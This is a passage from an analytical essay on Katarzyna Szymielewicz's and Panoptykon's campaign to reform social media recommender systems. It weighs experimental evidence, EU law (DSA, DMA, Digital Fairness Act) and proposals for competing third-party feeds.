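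The studies show that Facebook's controls failed Joanna. They are much weaker evidence that the algorithm exploited her anxiety, because Panoptykon didn't measure what other Polish users saw in the same weeks. Tabloid stories about sudden deaths are popular, and if they made up 40% of everybody's suggested posts, Joanna's 56% would be much weaker evidence than if they made up 5%. The first study is stronger on this point because the 21 labels show that Facebook had connected her with illness. Sapiezynski's account of why the button failed is plausible, but he couldn't see the algorithm. Other users also have weak controls. In a 2022 Mozilla study with over 20,000 volunteers, YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations and "Dislike" only 12%.

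### The 2023 briefing and "Safe by Default"

The DSA began to apply to the largest platforms on 25 August 2023. To coincide with this, Szymielewicz and Dorota Głowacka of Panoptykon drafted Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech's *Fixing Recommender Systems*, a briefing for the officials who would read the platforms' first risk assessments. It lists six ways in which recommender systems may cause harm:

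- They amplify content that almost breaks the rules, because people engage with it.
- They reward users who provoke strong reactions.
- They boost some groups and suppress others.
- They exploit personal weaknesses such as eating disorders.
- They include addictive features.
- They show adverts for jobs and housing unequally by race and sex.

Each hypothesis comes with questions for the platforms, such as how much weight each signal gets and whether people spend less time there when they choose a chronological feed.

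Some of the best evidence in the briefing comes from the companies. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts the closer those posts come to breaking Facebook's rules, wherever Facebook sets them. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, an emoji reaction, including the angry one, counted five times as much as a like. European political parties said they then had to post far more negative material because engagement with their positive posts had collapsed.

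Other evidence in the briefing is less relevant than it looks. A Facebook researcher found in 2016 that 64% of people who joined extremist groups did so because of the company's recommendations, but this was mainly about tools that suggest groups to join, not the order of posts in a feed. The briefing also cites a study which found that Twitter amplified the political right more than the left in six of seven countries, but it omits the study's finding of no evidence that Twitter amplified extreme parties more than moderate ones. Szymielewicz and Głowacka admit that researchers lack the data to separate the effects of design from ordinary human behaviour.

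People vs Big Tech's *Safe by Default* (March 2024), which Szymielewicz drafted with input from four other experts, is less tentative. The default feed it proposes would use only information people deliberately provide, such as declared interests and "show me less" clicks, and would ignore observed behaviour, the second of her three layers. Platforms would favour relevant posts from credible sources, ask people to think before sharing, and give them one button to reset the feed and another to block a subject completely. They would drop infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications that are on by default.

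However, most people tell platforms very little. Someone who never fills in a list of interests would get a generic feed, whereas TikTok can find videos that person enjoys by tracking what they watch. People may also ask for what they wish they read, such as long articles, and then scroll past it. The briefing accepts that its proposed changes could cause new harms and says platforms should test them first.

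### The 2026 essay

In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, published in February 2026, Szymielewicz makes the case on national security grounds. On the night of 10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Within hours, bots and fake accounts were blaming Ukraine. The head of Res Futura, which monitors online propaganda, said it had analysed around 200,000 mentions spreading the Russian version that night. Szymielewicz argues that platforms left Poland vulnerable by rewarding sensational and divisive posts, which an adversary can easily supply. She adds that Poland's last presidential election was decided by 1.8 percentage points, so well-timed manipulation could matter.

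The figure of 200,000 measures how much people and bots posted, not what the platforms recommended. A network of fake accounts posting hundreds of times a minute would also be prominent in a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first.

Szymielewicz cites Facebook's response to the 2020 US election as a precedent for changing how feeds are ranked. The company introduced 63 temporary measures, which included demoting posts that probably contained hate speech or that alleged voter fraud. She takes this as proof that platforms can change their ranking quickly when they want to. She also thinks that no company should be able to reshape political information on this scale without oversight, and the public still knows little about what the measures did.

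She would use the DSA instead. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create for elections, public debate, health and fundamental rights. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, if necessary by changing their recommender systems. She says the platforms reused old material in their first assessments and wrote little about design.

Her reading of Article 25, which bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, is bolder. Szymielewicz borrows an analogy from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, in which a party guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host takes this as a request for more and refills the bowl, although the guest hoped to eat more healthily. A platform makes the same mistake when it treats every impulsive click as a sign of what the user wants, and she argues that doing so systematically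 may amount to manipulation.

A court might disagree. The DSA defines recommender systems and interfaces separately, and Article 25 covers only interfaces. The article also excludes practices that the GDPR or EU consumer law already covers, which could include ranking based on personal data. Szymielewicz claims only that engagement-based ranking comes uncomfortably close to what Article 25 prohibits.

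Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Szymielewicz finds the results poor. The alternatives mostly show the newest or most popular posts, so they are either irrelevant or low in quality. They are also hard to find and never the default. Few people choose them and many of those soon switch back, which lets companies say that users prefer engagement-based ranking. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court addressed part of this problem by ordering Meta to remember Dutch users' choice of a non-profiled feed instead of returning them to the profiled one.

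She discusses two better ways to rank posts. One favours credible news outlets on political subjects. The other, bridging-based ranking, rewards posts that people on different sides approve of. Suppose 12% of government supporters and 1% of opposition supporters would like the video about Ukraine, while 5% and 4% would like the news report. A system that adds the two figures for each post puts the video ahead by 13 to 9, but one that multiplies them puts the report ahead by 20 to 12. X uses a more sophisticated version for Community Notes, user-written corrections that appear only if people who usually disagree find them helpful.

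Bridging, which ranks posts higher when people on opposing sides like them, can also go wrong. An accurate story about corruption in one party may rank low because only the other side likes it, and a false rumour about refugees that both sides enjoy would rank high.

### What experiments have found

In the largest test of feed ranking, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election. Those users spent less time on the platforms, which supports Szymielewicz's claim about the ranking's purpose. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but about two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

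This is a real problem for the view that engagement-based ranking is what divides people, but the experiment had two limitations. First, Facebook's emergency measures were in force for part of it. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later calculated that the share of misinformation in Facebook's normal feed fell by about a quarter in that period, so the comparison probably made the algorithm look better than it usually is. Second, the experiment changed only some people's feeds. If ranking does harm by encouraging political parties to post angrier material, people with a chronological feed see that material too.

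A 2023 audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues, published in 2025, comes closer to testing the potato-chip analogy. They asked 806 users about posts the algorithm picked for them and about the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political ones. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but it also showed users fewer posts from the other political side, which could strengthen echo chambers.

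Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and moved them up or down. Seeing fewer of these posts made people's feelings towards the other party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The effect was small but fast, and it shows that the order of a feed can change attitudes. It does not show that ranking for engagement put the hostile posts there.

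Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) may have found why the 2020 study detected so little. In 2023 they randomly assigned almost 5,000 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several current issues, but the views of those who left it didn't shift back, apparently because they had already followed accounts it had shown them. Switching off an algorithm after years of use is therefore a poor test of its effects. The experiment found no effect on hostility between the parties either, and its results may be specific to X.

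The evidence supports Szymielewicz fairly well on what engagement-based ranking selects, but only partly on how it affects people. None of these experiments tested the drone scenario, in which a foreign state floods the platforms overnight.

### The platforms' reply and the problem of "quality"

Nick Clegg, then in charge of Facebook's public affairs, answered this kind of criticism in 2021. He argued that Facebook has no commercial interest in outrage because advertisers don't want to appear beside it and unhappy users eventually leave. He added that users also shape their own feeds by choosing friends and pages. The Knight-Georgetown Institute partly agrees about the incentives and suggests that serving users' long-term interests could keep more of them. But in an experiment that Bocconi University describes, when a browser extension hid toxic posts, people engaged less with the remaining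 posts, saw fewer adverts and posted less toxic content themselves. A platform that cleaned up its feed might therefore do some good but lose money, at least at first. Cooper and Arnao argue that dominant platforms can neglect users' experience because they face little competition, and that regulation may be necessary.

Regulation raises the question of who decides what deserves to rank higher. Szymielewicz accepts that defining "quality" news is "easier said than done" and asks for transparent criteria that outlets can contest. Her suggested signals, such as transparent ownership and editorial standards, wouldn't have been enough in Poland. Until late 2023 the public broadcaster, TVP, had a known owner and a legal duty to be impartial, but it openly favoured the governing party. Small outlets might struggle to prove their credibility. The Commission can also fine platforms heavily, so a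 cautious company might demote anything controversial. Article 34 of the DSA offers some protection by listing freedom of expression and media pluralism among the things platforms must not endanger. Bridging avoids part of the problem because no authority has to pick the outlets.

Similar fears have held up Poland's law to enforce the DSA. In May 2025 the Commission decided to take Poland to the EU Court of Justice for failing to give a national authority the necessary powers. Parliament then passed a bill that would have granted those powers and let officials order platforms to block some illegal content. President Karol Nawrocki, who had won the close election Szymielewicz mentions, vetoed it in January 2026, calling it administrative censorship. The bill dealt with illegal posts and hardly touched ranking. The Commission itself enforces Articles 34 and 35 against the largest platforms,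 so it can still act despite the veto. But users are supposed to take complaints about a platform to their national authority, and the veto left Poland's authority without full powers.

### TikTok and the Romanian election

Szymielewicz expects the Commission's case against TikTok over the Romanian election to become a landmark. Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate sympathetic to Russia, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024 after a huge campaign on TikTok. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the result, and in December the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok's handling of risks to the election. The Commission will have to separate the effect of TikTok's ranking from the effect of the people exploiting it. Romanian intelligence pointed to foreign interference, while the investigative site Snoop reported that a mainstream Romanian party had paid for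 one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. TikTok says it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024.

Almost two years later, the Commission has not reached a decision. In October 2026 a Commission spokesman said it was still asking TikTok for a lot of evidence and that the company could face a fine of up to 6% of its global turnover, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Dumitrescu's *România a trimis la Bruxelles „date confidențiale” privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (2026) reported that the Commission would finish at the end of the year. Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's committee on protecting democracy, wants the results made public, as Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026) reports.

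The Commission has moved faster on mental health. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that infinite scroll and other parts of TikTok's design are addictive and break the DSA. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called this "categorically false". On 6 November the Commission issued a second preliminary finding, about the recommender system. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends, which can harm vulnerable adults as well as children. Panoptykon had said something very similar about Joanna's Facebook feed three years earlier.

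## Opening platforms to competing algorithms

Even if the Commission wins its case against TikTok, the company will still write its own algorithm. Szymielewicz has long argued that users should be able to get their feeds from someone other than the platform. In 2019 she published a manifesto that she later described as a call to reinvent the internet's "broken data ecosystem" and put users back in control. By 2026 she was calling her goal algorithmic pluralism, meaning that people on the same platform could choose among competing recommender systems.

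### The 2020 blueprint

Szymielewicz wrote *Making AI work for humans* with Amir Baradaran, a technologist and designer, and Richard Whitt, a lawyer who had worked at Google. It appeared in the Rockefeller Foundation's *AI+1* (2020), a collection of essays that came out of a meeting in Italy in October 2019. The three thought regulation was too slow and too weak, and that breaking up the big platforms would leave the same incentives in place. They proposed a new three-part structure for the web.

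The first is to separate the storage of data from its analysis. Facebook now does both: it holds people's posts and decides what to conclude from them. Under the plan it could keep the posts, but it would have to open a standard interface that let people check their data or move it elsewhere and let other companies build their own services. One company might offer a newsfeed that stops at 10 p.m., and another a feed fact-checked by a news agency. A developer could even ask to use statistical models that Facebook had trained, if a regulator agreed that this served competition or the public interest. The essay compares this to eminent domain, the state's power to take private property for public use. Eminent domain normally requires compensation, but the essay doesn't say what Facebook would get.

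Few people want to manage all this themselves, so the second part is a trusted agent with legal duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, like those a lawyer owes a client. The essay compares platforms to the seller's agent in a house sale, who may be friendly to the buyer but works for the seller. A sensible buyer therefore hires an agent too. A user's own agent might choose privacy settings, update software and filter what reaches the user.

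The third part is a personal AI assistant that does much of this work automatically. It would filter newsfeeds, present the user's terms to websites instead of accepting theirs, block sensors that collect data without permission, and dispute a bank's decision if the algorithm made an error.

Szymielewicz and her co-authors admitted that none of this was ready even to prototype. That is no longer true of the assistant, since Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension could reorder X feeds without X's co-operation. Making the assistant loyal to its user is harder, because one from a company that also sells adverts would have the same conflict of interest as the platforms. A loyal assistant would also show only rumours about refugees to a user who wanted nothing else. This matters little for an essay about individual freedom, but it is a problem for Szymielewicz's later argument that competing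 algorithms would protect democracy.

### The amendment that failed

Panoptykon took a narrower version of the idea to Brussels. In its response to the Commission's consultation on the DSA, the Panoptykon Foundation (2020) asked for a minimum standard of interoperability, the ability of one company's service to connect to and work with another's. People could then use independent tools to set the rules for their own feeds. Bits of Freedom's *Four interventions for a healthy public debate* (2021) made a similar demand. (Bits of Freedom is the Dutch group that later won the Amsterdam case about Meta's feeds.)

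The Commission's draft left this out, so Panoptykon wrote amendments and looked for members of the European Parliament to table them. Karolina Iwańska explained in EDRi's *Can the EU Digital Services Act contest the power of Big Tech* (2021) that the biggest platforms would have to let users choose recommender systems from other companies or non-profits. She imagined a Polish start-up or a media organisation offering one. In July 2021 the lead committee published more than 2,200 amendments, some of which would have allowed this. That November, Szymielewicz moderated a webinar on the subject. The Panoptykon Foundation (2021) described the aim as "unbundling" the hosting of posts from the choice of which posts people see.

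The DSA that the EU adopted in 2022 contains no such duty. Platforms design even the non-profiled feed that it requires.

### What happens when someone picks an outside feed

*Algorithmic plurality*, a paper by People vs Big Tech and the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 with contributions from Panoptykon, describes a person joining Instagram who is asked whether Instagram or another company should choose their posts. If they choose another company, they can still use Instagram's other features, such as messaging. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, calls this vertical interoperability, because the platform keeps running the network while outsiders provide services on top of it. Horizontal interoperability would let people on one network communicate with people on another.

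Szymielewicz's essays don't specify how competing algorithms would be engineered. In one plausible design, Joanna, the mother whose Facebook feed Panoptykon studied, could choose a health charity's feed that leaves out stories about illness and death.

1. Joanna authorises the charity in her Facebook settings, and can cancel this at any time.
2. When she opens the app, Facebook collects 1,500 recent posts that she is allowed to see, leaving out any it has removed as illegal or against its rules.
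3. Facebook sends the charity the text, author and time of each post.
4. The charity's algorithm scores the posts and returns a list of the best 50, in order.
5. Facebook displays those posts with its own adverts between them.

Facebook would still be responsible for removing illegal posts once it knew about them, because it stores them. The charity could hide more posts but couldn't restore any.

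Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, has worked in much this way since 2023. Anyone can run a custom feed. When a user opens one, the operator's server receives the user's identity and returns a list of post identifiers. Bluesky then adds the text and pictures, leaving out posts from accounts the user has blocked and anything its moderators have taken down.

Bluesky posts are public, though, so a feed's operator can collect them without access to private data. Many of Joanna's 1,500 posts come from friends who agreed to share them with her but not with a charity. Facebook has made this mistake before, when about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz and its maker obtained data through them on up to 87 million people. That data ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that favours letting outside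 software act for users, accepts that rules allowing this may create new privacy risks.

The safest answer is to limit outside feeds to public posts. This would have helped Joanna a lot, since most of the posts that upset her in 2023 were suggestions from Facebook rather than news from her friends. Another answer is to run the charity's algorithm on her phone, so that friends' posts never reach the charity. That protects privacy better but limits how large the algorithm can be.

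Szymielewicz wants competing feeds partly because Russia can exploit the present ones, but a front for Russian intelligence could run a competing feed too. It might offer a popular feed of "news the media won't show you" and collect a list of everyone who reads it. Regulators would have to check who owns each feed and how it protects data. They could do this without judging the feed's politics, but the owner of a rejected feed would call it censorship.

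Somebody would also have to pay for the charity's feed. If it had 100,000 users who each opened the feed ten times a day, the charity would have to score 1.5 billion posts daily. It could charge a subscription, find public funding or sell adverts, but a feed funded by adverts would have the same reason as Facebook to keep people scrolling. Szymielewicz would make platforms give access on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which normally allow them to charge a fee. The DMA already requires free interoperability for messaging services and operating systems, so her wording is more favourable to platforms than the current law.

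Facebook would still sell adverts in Joanna's feed and would lose money only if she used the app less. If she cut her time from 60 minutes a day to 45, it could show her about a quarter fewer adverts. Facebook would lose far more if she read its posts in another company's app, which might leave out the adverts altogether. Szymielewicz says such apps, known as third-party clients, are relatively easy to build, and cites popular ones for Reddit and Twitter. But Twitter banned them in January 2023. A few months later, Reddit announced charges that the developer of Apollo, a Reddit client, put at about $20 million a year. Apollo closed that June. She is right that the technology works, but a platform can block these apps whenever it likes unless the law prevents it.

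### Would people use them, and would it help?

Dorian Quelle and Alexandre Bovet (2025) studied five million Bluesky users and every custom feed from the network's launch in February 2023 to May 2024. People had created many feeds, but few users seemed to have adopted them. Leonhard Balduf and colleagues (2024) counted about 40,000 feeds and found that a single service, Skyfeed, hosted most of them, so a market with thousands of feeds can still depend on one company. Bluesky has grown several times over since then, and these figures may be out of date. But its early users had gone looking for an alternative to Twitter, and I expect the average Facebook user to be less interested in choosing an algorithm.

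Many more people would probably try an alternative feed if a screen asked them to choose one than if the option were buried in the settings. Under the DMA, people setting up a phone may see a screen like this for browsers, and makers of alternative browsers have reported a surge in use, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

People might also choose badly. Tech Policy Press' *Making media pluralism work in the age of algorithms* points out that users who don't notice what their feed leaves out are unlikely to look for it. The politically narrower feeds in Milli and colleagues' experiment give this worry some support.

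Simulations raise a deeper doubt about whether changing the ranking would fix much, even if everyone did it. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg (2025) built a small social network of 500 simulated users, each controlled by a language model with a personality based on American survey data. The users could post, repost and follow one another. Although the network had no elaborate engagement algorithm, it developed partisan echo chambers, a small elite with most of the followers, and extra attention for extreme views. They then tried six changes, including a chronological feed and bridging-based ranking. The improvements were modest, and some changes made things worse. The chronological feed, for example, spread attention more evenly but amplified extreme views. The simulated users may just reproduce the anger in their training data, so I would treat this as a warning and not a forecast. Everyone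 in the simulation also got the same kind of feed, so it does not directly test what happens when users can choose.

Meena Jagadeesan, Michael Jordan and Nika Haghtalab (2023) study user choice in a mathematical model of two platforms whose algorithms learn from their users and compete to attract them. Competition didn't reliably give users the best algorithm, even when both platforms learned from the same data, as rivals might under Szymielewicz's plan. This is partly because an algorithm has to show people unfamiliar posts to learn what they like, and each user would rather leave that testing to others.

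Outside feeds would therefore probably help people like Joanna, who know what is wrong with their feed and want something else. They would help much less on the night of a drone attack, when most people would still be using the default. Szymielewicz seems to accept this, since she wants safer defaults as well as more choice.

### The 2026 roadmap

In the second of her February 2026 essays, Szymielewicz argues that the EU could spend years trying to make platforms repair their own algorithms, because the Commission avoids risk, courts may read the DSA narrowly and companies look for ways around it. She thinks competition is more promising, and draws on a paper in which Sherif Elsayed-Ali and Robin Berjon argue for a market in recommender systems. But her plan needs the same Commission to write and enforce the access rules, and the same companies would challenge them in the same courts. The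 plan's advantage is that regulators wouldn't have to decide what a good feed looks like. She sets out three legal steps and invites readers to comment on a longer working paper about them.

Szymielewicz would first extend two DMA rules to social networks. Article 7 requires dominant messaging services to connect with smaller ones that ask, and Article 6(7) requires the owners of dominant operating systems to give other companies access to the phone features their own products use. She would then go further and let users replace a platform's ranking algorithm with an independent one.

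The DMA required the Commission to consider extending Article 7 in this way, and in April 2026 the Commission decided that it was "too early" to do so. Its contractor had found that social networks were technically harder to connect than messaging services and that demand was limited. The Commission also wanted more experience with messaging, where new providers have only recently connected to WhatsApp and Messenger. It concluded that the DMA doesn't need to be revised, so the extension is blocked for now.

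EFF replied that demand can't appear at scale for something people can't use, and that the internet already runs on complex systems that work together. A simpler reply on Szymielewicz's behalf is that the contractor's finding about demand concerned horizontal interoperability, such as following a TikTok user from Facebook. We can learn very little from it about whether people want a different algorithm on the platform they already use.

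A revised DMA would also leave out some of the platforms she targets. It covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as social networks, but not X. YouTube is listed as a video-sharing service, so a duty written only for social networks wouldn't apply to it. The DMA already lets people send their own data, such as their posts and likes, to another company. Joanna's charity could use this data to learn what she likes, but it wouldn't receive the posts it would need to rank.

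Her second step is to add to the Digital Fairness Act a right to use independent clients and a right to "fair optimisation", which would give people real alternatives in how a recommender system works. The Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border infringements, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. The rules would apply a year after the law enters into force.

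The proposal does give Szymielewicz something she asked for. Article 10 repeats the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces almost word for word, but drops the exception for practices that other EU laws cover. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, add that the draft treats continuing to use a service as a consumer decision, which should make it easier to apply the law to endless scrolling. However, Article 10 still refers only to interfaces, so it remains unclear, as in the DSA, whether the ban covers ranking.

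Platforms would also have to let users turn off addictive features, as Kitson (2026) reports in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*. Being able to turn off features in Instagram's own app would give users much less than a right to read Instagram in someone else's app. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at EDRi, Szymielewicz's former organisation, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Much the same objection could be made to asking people to choose an algorithm.

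The third step uses the DSA as it stands. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. If a platform offers several versions of its feed, Article 27(3) requires it to let users switch between them easily. Szymielewicz wants the Commission to enforce this first and then interpret the article more broadly, to encourage platforms to offer outside recommender systems too.

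This is the weakest of the three as a way to compel platforms. Article 27(3) applies to whatever options a platform already has and doesn't require it to add any. A court might also notice that Parliament had before it amendments on outside recommender systems in 2021 and that the final law left them out. She more modestly suggests that the Commission recommend outside feeds in its Article 35 guidance on how platforms can reduce the risks they create. The guidance isn't binding, but a platform under investigation would have a reason to follow it.

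Szymielewicz sees the revision of the DSA planned for 2027 as a chance to strengthen Article 27. At a minimum, she wants users to be able to decide which personal information a feed may use and to train the algorithm to follow their changing interests. In 2019, she asked companies to do much the same voluntarily.
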